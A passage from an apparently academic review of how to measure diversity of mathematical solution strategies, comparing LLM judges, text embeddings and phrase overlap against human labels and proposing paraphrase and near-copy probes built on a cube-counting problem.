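Human coders sometimes choose a different strategy label even when two AI coders agree. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash agreed on about 85% of labels. Human coders checked 261 of these and gave the same label for 84.7% (kappa 0.793), choosing a different one in about 40 cases. Sending people only the labels on which the AI coders disagreed would miss such cases.

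The roughly 40 disagreements with the human coders would be very hard to explain if the AI coders made their mistakes independently. To agree 85% of the time, each AI coder would have to be right about 92% of the time. Both would then be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of outputs, and they would not always choose the same wrong label. Fewer than 1% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong, or about two in the sample of 261. The human coders would have to be wrong in the other 38 or so disagreements.

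The validity labels make that explanation less plausible. People checked 267 outputs on which the AI coders agreed about validity, and disagreed with them on only one. Identifying a strategy is harder than checking an argument, so some of the 40 strategy disagreements may still be human slips. But people who checked validity that carefully probably did not get 15% of the strategies wrong through inattention. More likely, the two AI coders interpreted some of the categories differently from the people.

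This could happen because the AI coders had the same list, notes and examples, and read the same summaries. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they may associate a word such as "transformation" with the same kind of solution. Both models might then give the same answer on an ambiguous output that would divide human coders.

The AI coders agreed on every label for 740 outputs. If people would have chosen another strategy for 15% of these, they would disagree with somewhat fewer than 111 final strategy labels, since invalid solutions do not have one. Reviewing only the 184 outputs on which the AI coders disagreed would not correct any of these labels.

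Shared errors also weaken majority voting. Three judges who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority on 94% of pairs. If they are always wrong on the same pairs, the majority is right on 85%, no better than one judge alone. Real judges will fall somewhere between these cases. To find out where, researchers need to compare each judge's verdicts with human labels and check how often the judges are wrong on the same pairs, since high agreement among judges could come from accuracy or a shared bias.

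An LLM judge might also accept more of the distinctions in solutions from its own model family, because they might seem more natural to it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 coded its own solutions, and Gemini-3.1-flash coded those of a closely related model.

In Lee and colleagues' test of distinct plans, each judge did better than the other on plans written by its own model. On GPT-5.2's plans, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.914, and Claude had 0.865. On Claude's plans, Claude had 0.833 and GPT-5.2 had 0.808. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5.2 had the higher precision on both sets, so these results are a reason to test for favouritism but not evidence of it.

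### Is a judge as good as a second human good enough?

The best case for accepting such a judge comes from Erata and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the same 50 explanations as their two experts. Claude's kappa was 0.45 with one expert and 0.48 with the other, while the kappa between the experts was 0.37. These kappas and how often each rater used each label imply that Claude agreed with the first expert on about 29 explanations and with the second on about 31. The experts agreed with each other on 25.

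With only 50 explanations, each kappa has a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so Claude's advantage could be chance. Even a real advantage would not be especially impressive, because when two experts disagree, a judge that chooses sensible labels will often match one of them. The experts agreed on half of the explanations, so a judge that matched both experts on that half and one of them on the rest could match each expert 75% of the time on average without knowing anything they do not.

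Claude's prompt contains five worked examples, all explanations on which two human annotators had agreed about the main heuristic. If these five were among the 50 test items, Claude had already seen some of the answers. Removing them would lower Claude's kappas to roughly 0.38 and 0.41 and the experts' kappa to about 0.29, so Claude's would still be higher.

The distribution of labels is a bigger problem. Claude put 48 of the 50 explanations into the four most common categories, whereas the two experts put 39 and 40 there. Claude never chose clause elimination, which the experts chose two and three times, and it chose structural patterns only once, while the experts chose it four and three times. So a judge can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other and still miss rarer strategies that both experts use. This matters when counting strategies, and the overall kappa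 does not show it.

The disputed mathematics pairs show the same weakness more clearly. Two judges could answer all 64 undisputed pairs correctly but differ on every disputed pair, with one always answering "same" and the other always answering "different". Both would score 90% against individual annotators, which is the highest possible score and ten points above a second annotator's. But the first judge would tend to find fewer strategies than the second in any set with many borderline solutions.

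Human judges have biases too, but some of their errors cancel in a group because annotators differ in how readily they call two solutions different. A single LLM judge applies much the same bias to thousands of solutions, and running it again will not remove that bias. This may do little harm in a comparison between two models if the bias affects both equally. In Sun and colleagues' study, however, the judge made models with more invented steps look more varied.

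Agreeing with a human annotator as well as a second human does is therefore a sensible minimum for a judge, and it may be enough for clear-cut pairs. GPT-5.2 contradicted both annotators on only 2 of 80 pairs, so it should usually recognise that a calculus solution and a geometric one use different strategies. If a conclusion depends on borderline pairs, researchers also need to know whether the judge tends to label them as the same strategy or different ones, and whether that tendency is the same for every model being compared.

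Newer models should make fewer mathematical slips, but the improvement would be hard to detect on these 80 pairs because GPT-5.2 makes only two errors on the undisputed ones. Any much larger gain against the final labels would have to come from agreeing more often with how the researchers resolved the 16 disputed pairs. If several people judged each pair, an LLM judge could instead estimate the share who say "same", and researchers could check whether it is less confident on pairs where people agree less.

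## Can text embeddings tell one strategy from another?

Text embeddings can often distinguish a set of solutions that all use one strategy from a set that uses two, but they do poorly on single pairs and on smaller differences between sets. Lee and colleagues compared several measures and found that embedding distance was a worse guide to strategy than a count of the two-word phrases that solutions share. The main attraction of embeddings is their low cost.

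### From distances to groups

Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts that appear in similar contexts. Embedding n solutions takes n model calls, and calculating every cosine distance between them then takes almost no computation. Having an LLM judge every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) studied 992 exam solutions to four thermodynamics problems. Asking an LLM about every pair of solutions to the same problem would have taken 122,525 calls.

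Embeddings save fewer calls if the judge clusters solutions in batches, as GPT-5.2 did when it sorted 64 solutions in nine calls. But each embedding call still takes much less compute than a call to a large model. This matters in training, where some researchers reward a model for producing solutions whose embeddings are far apart.

Applying a distance threshold to each pair of solutions separately can give contradictory results. Hierarchical clustering avoids this. It starts with every solution in its own group and keeps joining the two closest groups until no two groups are closer than the threshold. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members under average linkage, and the largest distance under complete linkage.

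In the invented distances for the cubes problem, the bijection (A) is 0.15 from the first piece of casework (B), and B is 0.20 from the second (C). If A is 0.30 from C, the program joins A and B first. C is then 0.25 from their group under average linkage and 0.30 under complete linkage. A threshold of 0.18 gives {A, B} and {C}, which is the right number of strategies but the wrong grouping. With a threshold of 0.27, average linkage puts all three solutions together and complete linkage keeps C apart, so the strategy count depends on the choice of linkage.

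Choosing a sensible threshold requires labelled pairs, and a threshold that suits one problem may not suit the next. Instead of using a threshold, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer stopped the clustering at a fixed number of groups. They tried every number from 2 to 80 and used the human scores to pick the best one, which they acknowledge makes their results optimistic. A researcher who wants to count strategies cannot use this method, because the number of groups is what she is trying to find out.

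### Text that every solution shares

Lee and colleagues found a real case like the invented one above. Two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used a different mechanism but had notation much like the second's. By both embedding distance and phrase overlap, the two discriminant solutions were less similar than the second and third, which used different strategies.

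They attribute such reversals partly to changes in wording, which the next section covers, and partly to shared scaffolding, which is material that most correct solutions contain whatever their strategy. It includes the restated conditions, the common setup and the answer format. Nearly every solution to the cubes problem mentions 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, divides factorials and ends with 1,260. If this material fills most of the text, the few sentences that differ in strategy hardly change the embedding.

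To measure scaffolding, they calculated for each word the share of a problem's correct solutions that contain it. They averaged these shares over the words in each solution, then averaged the results over the problem's solutions. For example, suppose one of a problem's three solutions has 50 words. If 30 of those words appear in all three solutions and the other 20 appear only in that one, its score is (30 × 1 + 20 × 1/3)/50, or 73%. They split the 20 problems in their human-labelled set at the median score, 61.2%, and checked how well each measure separated same-strategy pairs from different-strategy pairs. Both embedding distance and phrase overlap did substantially worse on the problems with more shared text.

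This test uses human labels, so it doesn't depend on an LLM's idea of a strategy. But each side of the split has only about ten problems and 40 pairs. The 61.2% also overstates how much of a solution is scaffolding, since it includes everyday words such as "the" and "so". Overlap also rises when most solutions to a problem use the same strategy, because they share that strategy's vocabulary. Some of the high-overlap problems may therefore be ones where the models seldom varied their strategy. Scaffolding plausibly makes it harder for embeddings to tell strategies apart, but the split doesn't measure how much.

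### One strategy more or less

In a larger test, Lee and colleagues checked whether a measure gives a higher diversity score to whichever of two sets of solutions contains more strategies. Three base models, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-32B, each wrote 32 solutions per problem, and the GPT-5.2 judge clustered the correct ones by strategy. For each problem, the researchers then drew 500 pairs of four-solution sets. One set in each pair covered t strategies and the other t + 1, with the solutions spread as evenly as possible across the strategies. A measure's concordance is the share of pairs in which it gives the set with t + 1 strategies the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

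They tested five measures:

- cosine distance between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B;
- phrase distance, which depends on the share of two-word sequences that two solutions have in common;
- Self-BLEU, another measure of shared phrases;
- the share of equations in a set that are unique;
- Reasoning Path Divergence, a measure by Ju and colleagues that compares solutions step by step.

All five did well at tier 1, where one set has a single strategy and the other has two. Concordance dropped sharply at tier 2 (two strategies versus three) and tier 3 (three versus four). The same happened with sets of six solutions, with problems from OlympiadBench, and with four other embedding models, two of them built for code.

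This is partly arithmetic, however. A set of four solutions has six pairs, and scores that average the distances between pairs depend on how many of the six contain two different strategies.

| Tier | Strategies in the smaller and larger set | How the four solutions divide | Pairs with different strategies | Problems per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 against 2 + 2 | 0 against 4 | 102–178 |
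| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 + 2 against 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 against 5 | 92–112 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 against 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 against 6 | 57–60 |

Going from one strategy to two changes four pairs, and each later step changes only one. The average distance therefore rises by only a quarter as much at tiers 2 and 3 as at tier 1, while the random variation in wording stays about the same. A measure with a concordance of 75% at tier 1 would therefore get only about 57% at the other two. We would expect this drop from any measure that noisy, even if it had no particular difficulty with fine distinctions.

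This makes the result for single pairs more informative, but the measures still fall short, because a count of correctly identified strategies would score 100% at every tier. In the single-pair test, Lee and colleagues drew one same-strategy pair and one different-strategy pair from the same problem and checked which had the larger distance. Cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models, and phrase distance was the strongest for two of them. Reasoning Path Divergence did not beat phrase distance, although it uses an LLM to break each solution into steps. Scores were in about the same range as at tier 1 and varied a lot from problem to problem.

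Even these scores overstate how well a distance threshold would work, because ranking two pairs from the same problem is easier than deciding whether a single pair uses the same strategy. If the distances for same-strategy and different-strategy pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and a measure ranks 70% of comparisons correctly, the best threshold would classify only about 64% of pairs correctly in a balanced set. A single threshold for all problems would do worse. In the same study, the two human labels for each pair matched 80% of the time.

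Lee and colleagues do not explain why simple phrase overlap did better than an embedding. One possibility is that a telltale phrase such as "the discriminant" still appears in a list of two-word sequences but has little influence on a vector that summarises a page of text.

The strategy labels in all these concordance tests came from an LLM judge, which matched 85% of the human labels. If the judge mislabelled 15% of pairs at random, a perfect distance would score only 85% in the pairwise test, and one with a true score of 75% would score about 68%. Random errors would bring every measure closer to 50% without changing their order, so they cannot explain why cosine distance came last. Systematic errors could explain it, because if the judge sometimes relied on wording when it sorted solutions, its mistakes would raise phrase distance's score.

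### Comparisons with human experts

Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, compared embeddings with experts directly, though on teachers' comments instead of solutions. They wanted to know whether two texts express the same idea regardless of style, which is close to the question about strategies. In one part of the study, teachers and language models commented on transcripts of maths lessons. Ten experienced maths educators then made 640 choices, each time picking from three comments the one whose assessment of the students' understanding differed most from the others. In the other part, seven English teachers made 458 such choices among comments on student essays.

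The researchers turned the similarity scores from each automated method into a probability that each comment was the odd one out. They compared these probabilities with the experts' choices using Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Method | Distance from experts, maths comments | Distance from experts, essay comments |
|---|---|---|
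| Equal probability for all three comments | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| 16 embedding models | 0.650–0.653 | 0.481–0.490 |
| The same, without the main shared directions | 0.665–0.699 | 0.485–0.586 |
| GPT-4.1, rating the similarity of pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On the maths comments, all 16 embedding models scored about the same as uniform guessing, but the scoring method makes such a result likely. To find the probability that A is the odd one out, Nam and colleagues in effect divided the similarity of B and C by the sum of all three similarities. Suppose that B and C have a similarity of 0.90, and A has a similarity of 0.80 to each of them. A is clearly the odd one out, but its probability is only 0.90/2.50 = 36%, compared with 32% for each of the others. If the experts all chose A, this answer would score 0.632, only slightly better than the 0.650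 for uniform guessing. Embeddings of texts on one topic tend to have similarities that are all high and close together, so embeddings that identified the odd one out in every set of three could still score little better than guessing.

GPT-4.1 also scored lower with the same conversion. On the maths comments, it beat uniform guessing by 0.109 when it chose the odd one out directly, but by only 0.026 when it rated pairs and the researchers converted its ratings. Rating pairs may be a harder task, but the published gap between the LLM and the embeddings probably exaggerates the difference in what they can distinguish.

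Better evidence against the embeddings comes from an attempt to improve them. Nam and colleagues removed the directions along which the vectors varied most, a published technique that spreads the similarities out. This worsened all 16 models' scores on the maths comments. A program that picked one of three comments at random, with complete confidence, would score about 0.667. Nearly all the adjusted embeddings scored that badly or worse, so once their answers were no longer close to uniform, they were not noticeably better than chance.

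The results on essays were less discouraging. A second adjustment brought the embeddings' scores to between 0.415 and 0.480. The best embedding scored higher than GPT-4.1's converted ratings but lower than its direct choices. Whether embeddings reflect ideas therefore depends on the material and on how one processes the vectors, so good results on essays are weak evidence that embeddings would work on mathematics.

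The physics study by Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer is closer to mathematical problem solving, but it mainly compares exam scores rather than strategies. GPT-5.4 transcribed handwritten solutions from 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich in five ways, from a literal copy to a narrative of what the student did. The researchers embedded each version with nine setups and checked whether solutions with similar vectors had received similar scores from human graders.

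The relationship between embedding similarity and score similarity was consistent but weak. The best rank correlation was 0.198, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. Even the pairs with the most similar embeddings differed in score by almost as much as random pairs. This is a good reason not to grade by embedding, but it is little evidence about whether embeddings capture strategy. Two students can use the same strategy and get different scores because one made a sign error, or use different strategies and both get full marks, so even an embedding that captured strategy perfectly might correlate with scores no better than these did.

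A small synthetic experiment in the same study is more relevant. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, each phrased differently. They then made three near-copies of every statement, each with one of three conceptual errors, such as measuring temperature in degrees Celsius instead of on the absolute scale. In the embeddings, each correct statement lay close to its own three flawed copies. If the embeddings had reflected the physics, statements with the same error would have lain close together instead. The researchers compare this result to the way novices tend to sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by principle.

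This test used only 20 sentences and one embedding model, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it. It was also unusually hard, because the researchers changed the meaning while keeping the wording almost identical. In real solutions, wording usually varies with strategy to some extent. For example, a solver who uses a bijection is likely to write about matching or pairing. That probably explains why embeddings can recognise large differences in strategy. They are least dependable when similarity in wording doesn't reflect similarity in strategy, as in the two pieces of casework on the cubes.

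### Three remedies

If scaffolding is the problem, an obvious remedy is to remove it by mean-centring, which subtracts the average vector of all solutions to a problem from each solution's vector. This helps only if the remaining differences reflect strategy.

Suppose a vector has three coordinates, the first for what all solutions to the cubes problem share, the second for strategy and the third for writing style. Four solutions, by bijection or casework and in a terse or chatty style, could have the vectors (6, ±1, ±2). The cosine distance is then 0.05 between two terse solutions with different strategies, and 0.20 between a terse and a chatty solution with the same strategy. Subtracting the average vector, (6, 0, 0), increases these distances to 0.40 and 1.60, but the solutions with the same strategy are still four times as far apart as the ones with different strategies.

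Something like this happened with the Carnot statements, where centring made the groups based on wording more distinct. In the exam data, centring brought no clear gain when Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compared pairs, and ordinary cosine similarity gave the highest correlation. The ten best clusterings all used centred vectors, but they were ranked by how similar the solutions' scores were within each group. Mean-centring takes so little computation that it is worth trying, but these results give no reason to expect it to favour strategy over style.

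A second remedy is to have an LLM describe the method and embed that description, which should remove differences in notation and layout. In the exam study, the highest correlation with scores rose from 0.142 for literal copies to between 0.182 and 0.198 for the narrative and structured versions. This improvement is small, and it again concerns scores rather than strategies.

Reasoning Path Divergence is a version of this remedy that Lee and colleagues did test on strategies. An LLM writes each solution as a list of steps, and an embedding model turns every step into a vector. For each step of the first solution, the program finds the closest step in the second, and it then averages these smallest distances:

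d(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where a₁, …, aₘ are the steps of A and the bⱼ are the steps of B. The averaging may be one reason for its disappointing result. Yang and colleagues define a strategy by a single decisive move, and a solution may have only one such step among eight. If that step lies 0.50 from anything in the other solution and the remaining seven have close matches at 0.05, the average is only 0.11. Two solutions with the same strategy but slightly different routine steps, each 0.15 from its closest match, would look further apart.

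Embeddings also lose much of their cost advantage over an LLM judge if an LLM first has to describe the method in every solution. Describing 64 solutions takes 64 calls, whereas Lee and colleagues' judge can cluster that many in nine longer calls.

The third remedy is to train a model to represent strategies. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies* (Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar, 2026) uses records of seventh-graders playing an algebra game. In one problem, the student has to turn 11 + 55 + y + 89 + 45 into 100 + y + 100, for instance by adding 11 and 89 and then 55 and 45. The records include every intermediate expression, so the researchers could embed the expressions and subtract each vector from the next. The difference represents the change the student made rather than the expression itself. The steps from x + 1 + 1 to x + 2 and from y + 5 + 5 to y +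 10 involve different symbols, but the change is much the same.

This worked well for single steps. The vectors for expressions clustered by problem, whereas the vectors for changes overlapped across problems and clustered by operation, such as addition or factoring. Pradhan and colleagues then trained a second model on 81,306 solution sequences to combine the changes into one vector per solution. A simple classifier predicted which operations a student had used somewhat better from that vector than from a plain average of the expressions' embeddings, with an overall F1 score of 86.1% against 80.9%. But when every type of operation counted equally, the score was only 21.8%, so the vectors carry little information about rare operations. They were also worse than the plain average for predicting whether a solution was efficient, at 88.9% against 96.0%.

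None of this establishes that two solutions with similar vectors use the same strategy. Pradhan and colleagues had no human strategy labels and relied on indirect evidence, such as the finding that students whose solutions were more diverse by this measure did better on later tests, after allowing for their earlier scores. The training method is another reason for doubt, because it pulls together two slightly perturbed copies of the same sequence and pushes apart any other sequences in the same batch. A student who adds 55 and 45 first and then 11 and 89 has arguably used the same strategy as one who adds the pairs in the reverse order, yet training would push their solutions apart. The method also needs a clean record of algebraic expressions, but the decisive step in a solution like the bijection on the cubes is in prose.

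A more direct approach would be to train an embedding model on same-strategy verdicts, so that it places B and C close together and A farther away. The 80 pairs with human labels are far too few. An LLM judge could label thousands more, but the embedding model would learn to reproduce the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

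## Do changes of wording or notation alter the verdict?

The two discriminant solutions in the last section happened to look less alike than two solutions with different strategies. Researchers can create such cases on purpose by rewording a solution while keeping its strategy, or by changing the strategy while keeping most of the words. A dependable judge or distance measure should give the same verdict after rewording and a new one after a change of strategy. It has to pass both tests, because a judge that always answers "same" would pass the first and one that always answers "different" would pass the second.

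### Rewording and distance measures

Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions at two levels, with three paraphrases for each original. Level 1 changes only local wording or notation, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Level 2 also changes the overall presentation, for example from a wordy explanation to a compact one. They then compared the rewritten same-strategy pairs with different-strategy pairs in their original wording. Level 1 changes alone made the same-strategy pairs farther apart than the different-strategy pairs, by both phrase distance and cosine distance. Level 2 added little to this distance.

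The line equation shows why phrase distance is so sensitive. Phrase distance is one minus the fraction of two texts' distinct two-word sequences that appear in both. If each symbol between spaces counts as a word, y = mx + b contains four such sequences and mx − y + b = 0 contains six. They share only "+ b", so the distance is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89, although the two equations describe the same line. In a full solution, the unchanged text would lower the distance.

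However, Lee and colleagues rewrote only the same-strategy pairs, which makes the comparison uneven. Rewriting the different-strategy pairs too would presumably have made the solutions in those pairs look less similar as well. The experiment therefore shows that a change of wording can outweigh a change of strategy, but not that the measures lose all information about strategy once the wording varies.

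Results can look much better on solutions that nobody has deliberately reworded. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) clustered correct solutions by embedding, with one distance threshold for all problems. Two university faculty members labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, ignoring wording and notation, and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. On held-out pairs, the clustering had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.

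How good the precision is depends on how many of the held-out pairs used the same strategy. If half did, the precision and recall imply that the program wrongly joined about 11% of the different-strategy pairs. If 80% did, which is plausible for problems with one dominant method, it wrongly joined about 46%. The recall means that the program split 16% of the same-strategy pairs, whatever their share, and ordinary variation in wording may account for many of those errors.

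Embeddings have more trouble with near-copies. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark in which a program must find a rewritten version of a maths problem among 117,088 documents. For each problem, the collection also contains three near-misses, which are copies with a small edit that changes the problem. On the hardest tier, where the correct document is heavily disguised, the public embedding models tested almost never ranked it first. A model that relies on surface wording will rank the near-misses above the correct document.

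Yet when given an olympiad problem, one of the same models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, ranked the same problem in another language first about 85% of the time. Shared formulas probably helped, but the main difference may be that this test had no near-misses. An embedding can apparently match the same content across languages and still rank a near-copy higher when one is available. The test used problem statements rather than solutions, but solutions to one problem also resemble one another closely, partly because they share scaffolding.

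### Telling a judge to ignore wording

An LLM judge can at least receive instructions about what to ignore. Lee and colleagues added two repairs after their early prompts produced too many false splits. One is a list of differences that do not justify a new group:

- notation and variable names;
- the order of steps and the level of detail;
- algebraic cleanup and verification steps;
- equivalent reformulations of the same core idea.

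The other is the final check for groups that differ only in execution.

The last item on the list is less clear than the others because the judge must decide what the core idea is. Elsewhere in the prompt, Lee and colleagues treat slope as a ratio and slope as a trigonometric angle as different viewpoints. Writing y = x tan θ + b instead of y = mx + b is therefore only a change of notation under one rule, but possibly a change of strategy under another.

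Lee and colleagues do not report testing the finished judge on their paraphrases. Its 85% agreement with the human labels is indirect evidence that it can handle changes of wording, because the labelled solutions varied naturally in wording. But it is unclear how many of its 12 errors came from wording, or whether the repairs caused new false merges. Lee and colleagues also don't report how often the early trials produced false splits, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

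*Hermes* (2026) reports a similar bias in a judge that compares the instructions given to solvers rather than their finished solutions. According to the judge's prompt, judges too often choose "different methods" when only the wording of the instructions differs. To counter this, the judge lists the techniques that each instruction explicitly names. If any instruction names none, the judge must conclude that the instructions ask for the same thing.

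That rule may suit instructions, which tell a solver what to do, but it would work badly on solutions. Solution A of the cubes problem describes a one-to-one matching without naming a technique, so the rule would count it as the same strategy as the casework in B. The verdict would also depend on what a solver calls her method, which may not be the method she uses.

Other researchers' lists of differences to ignore are not identical. Huang and colleagues exclude differences in response length and in the order of equivalent calculations. *DyJR* (2026) describes a judge that also ignores minor reparameterisations, which are small changes in how a solver sets up the variables. C's triples (r, b, g) could be one of these. In *DISA* (2026), the judge rates the diversity of a whole set from 1 to 5 and treats differences in arithmetic, notation and wording as trivial. Its prompt, taken from earlier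 work, reserves the lowest score for sets in which at least 14 responses use essentially the same approach. But the judge receives only eight responses, so even eight identical solutions cannot literally qualify for the lowest score.

An LLM judge may break a sensible rule even when the rule is in its prompt. *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) describes how researchers repeatedly tried to fix two LLM judges that compared pairs of database queries. In each round, both judges labelled a new batch, a human expert settled the labels, and the researchers used the expert's decisions to make changes, which they tested on the next batch. Sometimes a judge kept breaking a rule that was already in its prompt. The researchers then stopped adding instructions, because more would have overfitted the prompt to examples they had already seen. The two judges also erred in different directions, so a fix that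 helps one judge may be wrong for another.

### Paraphrase tests of LLM judges

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) directly tests whether rewording affects LLM judges, but on a different task. The judge has to find the step where a recorded attempt at a task went wrong. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reworded the reasoning at that step or, as a control, at the step before it.

| Judge | Correct with original wording | Faulty step reworded | Previous step reworded |
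|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 174 of 285 | 178 | 169 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 167 of 285 | 168 | 166 |

None of these changes in accuracy is distinguishable from chance, but individual verdicts can change even when accuracy doesn't. For GPT-4.1, the change in accuracy after rewording the faulty step has a margin of error from −2.2 to +4.9 percentage points. That width implies that roughly 25 answers switched between right and wrong, with nearly as many getting worse as getting better. Some would probably have switched if GPT-4.1 had judged the same record twice.

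The test is also less demanding than a paraphrase test for strategies. It changed one step in a longer record, whereas two solutions with the same strategy can differ in every sentence. The judge also had to find an error, which usually remains an error when reworded, rather than decide whether two descriptions express the same idea.

### Length, order and announced methods

LLM judges that rate answer quality have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a particular position. These biases do not carry over directly to strategy verdicts, because the judge is not choosing the better solution. Length could still affect a strategy verdict, because a long solution spells out steps that a short one leaves implicit, and a judge might mistake the extra steps for a different method.

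Fu and colleagues checked whether solution length affected their embedding clusters. They compared two training methods on 441 problems, using eight correct solutions per method for each problem. The solutions from their own method formed 0.37 more clusters per problem on average. When they matched the solutions for length, the difference was 0.34, so length explains little of it. Length could still change individual verdicts, however, and the check didn't involve an LLM judge.

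Huang and colleagues shuffled the strategy summaries before the judge clustered them, to guard against order effects. They also hid which training method had produced each summary and whether its answer was correct. Shuffling keeps an order effect from systematically favouring one method, but individual verdicts may still depend on the order. In pairwise judging, one can measure this dependence by presenting every pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

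A strategy verdict may also be wrong because a solution misstates its own method. For example, a model might write "We use a geometric approach" and then solve the problem with algebra. A judge that reads the full solution can notice the mismatch, but one that reads only a summary can't if the summary repeats the false claim. Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the summarizing model to describe the strategy actually attempted. Yang and colleagues used the tested models' own summaries, so their AI coders had less protection against this error.

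In some tasks, researchers can avoid all of these cues by having a program identify the solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) does this with the same executable check that assigns the training reward, so wording cannot influence the result. The paper acknowledges that this is a narrower measure of diversity. It works only for tasks where a program can tell the different solutions apart, and no simple program can tell whether someone counted the cube towers by a bijection or by cases.

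### A set of probes for the cubes problem

For mathematical strategies, then, somebody has to test the judge. The cubes problem can supply a small set of probes, each of which changes one thing about a known solution. Four are easy to make from B and C:

- **Paraphrase:** B in entirely different words.
- **Renamed variables:** C with x, y and z in place of r, b and g.
- **Reordered steps:** B with the green case first and the red case last, so that the sum is 560 + 420 + 280.
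- **False label:** B with the opening sentence "We use a clever bijection."

The remaining probe needs a different central idea in nearly the same words. **Solution D** starts exactly like B, splitting the towers by the colour of the unused cube and finding 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 towers in which that cube is red. It then replaces B's other two cases with a symmetry argument. In a randomly chosen tower, each of the nine cubes is equally likely to be the unused one. Two of the nine are red, so the 280 towers are 2/9 of the total, and the total is 280 × 9/2 = 1,260. This is valid because every colour pattern corresponds to the same number of towers of numbered cubes, 2!3!4! = 288.

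| Comparison | Expected verdict | Error if the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| B and its paraphrase | Same | False split |
| C and C with renamed variables | Same | False split |
| B and B with reordered steps | Same | False split |
| B and B with a false label | Same | False split |
| A and B with a false label | Different | False merge |
| B and D | Different | False merge |

The false-split rate is the share of pairs expected to be "same" that the judge calls "different", and the false-merge rate is the share of pairs expected to be "different" that it calls "same". Building these six comparisons for each of 20 problems would give 80 pairs that should be "same" and 40 that should be "different". If the judge wrongly splits 8 and wrongly merges 12, its false-split rate is 10% and its false-merge rate is 30%. Its overall accuracy of 83% would not show the difference between these rates.

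It also helps to separate the errors by probe. If 10 of the 12 false merges involve near-copies like D, the judge wrongly merges half of the 20 near-copies but is rarely misled by a label. But error rates from probes should not be used to correct an ordinary strategy count, because the probes are designed to mislead and real solutions are seldom as misleading.

Some errors will have nothing to do with the change being tested, so the judge should also compare A with the original B and repeat some comparisons unchanged. If it already classes A and the original B as the same strategy, the false label did not cause the mistake. If 4% of its verdicts change on a simple repeat and 10% change with a false label added, the label probably accounts for only about 6 percentage points.

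An embedding gives distances instead of verdicts, so its error rates depend on the threshold for calling two strategies the same. A simpler test, which needs no threshold, is whether B is closer to each of its rewritten versions than to D. D has an advantage over the paraphrase in phrase distance because it copies B's opening.

The expected verdicts need checking too. I would be wrong to treat D as beyond dispute:

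Someone who defines strategies broadly might say that B and D both use casework on the unused cube. Several mathematicians should therefore label each near-copy before anyone uses it, and any pairs they disagree on should go in a separate set.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) offers a useful way to check the rewritten versions. Five LLM judges compare a new proof, step by step, with an abstract list of the original's methods. For B, the list might be "split by the missing colour, count each case, add". An LLM that checks probes may share the weaknesses of the judge being tested, so a person should inspect at least a sample.

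If one LLM wrote every probe from one prompt, a model could score well by learning what that prompt's rewrites look like. Habibullah and colleagues trained an embedding model on rewrites and near-misses made with their benchmark's own published prompt. The model's success rate rose from 8% to 62% on the easiest tier but fell from 85% to 66% on the problems printed in two languages. It had learned much about the prompt's style of rewriting and had become worse at recognising real duplicates. Probes from several writers, including people, would make this shortcut easier to detect, particularly if researchers report the results for each writer separately.

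The set also has to cover many problems, because a single near-copy can show that a judge makes a certain mistake but not how often. A judge that gets all 60 of 60 near-copies right, each from a different problem, could still have a false-merge rate of up to about 5% on near-copies of that kind.

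## How does the fineness of the strategy categories change agreement?

Two raters can understand every line of two solutions and still disagree about whether the strategy is the same, because they have different ideas of how much detail matters. Two more solutions to the cubes problem show this.

**Solution E** uses a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients are used for counting. The solver multiplies together one bracket per colour, (1 + x + x²/2!)(1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3!)(1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + x⁴/4!), and then multiplies the coefficient of x⁸ by 8!.

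**Solution F** is GPT-5.4's solution from earlier, which starts with all 3⁸ colourings and uses inclusion–exclusion to subtract the towers with too many cubes of some colour.

Yang and colleagues put both in the same family as B's casework. This grouping is well supported for E. The coefficient of x⁸ is 1/144 + 1/96 + 1/72, and multiplying these terms by 8! gives 280, 420 and 560, the counts for B's three cases, so the polynomial is a compact way of listing them.

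The case for F is weaker. One can say that F also sorts towers by how many cubes of each colour they have, and that finding the 3,489 towers with too many reds takes some casework of its own. But B's cases never overlap, whereas 406 of F's unwanted towers have both too many red and too many blue cubes. The two methods also respond differently to a change in the problem. For towers of seven cubes, B needs six cases, one for each possible pair of unused colours, while F still has only three kinds of excess to remove. (A's matching fails altogether, because swapping two unused cubes of different colours gives a new arrangement of nine but the same tower.)

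The number of strategies among A, B, C, E and F therefore depends on the level of detail:

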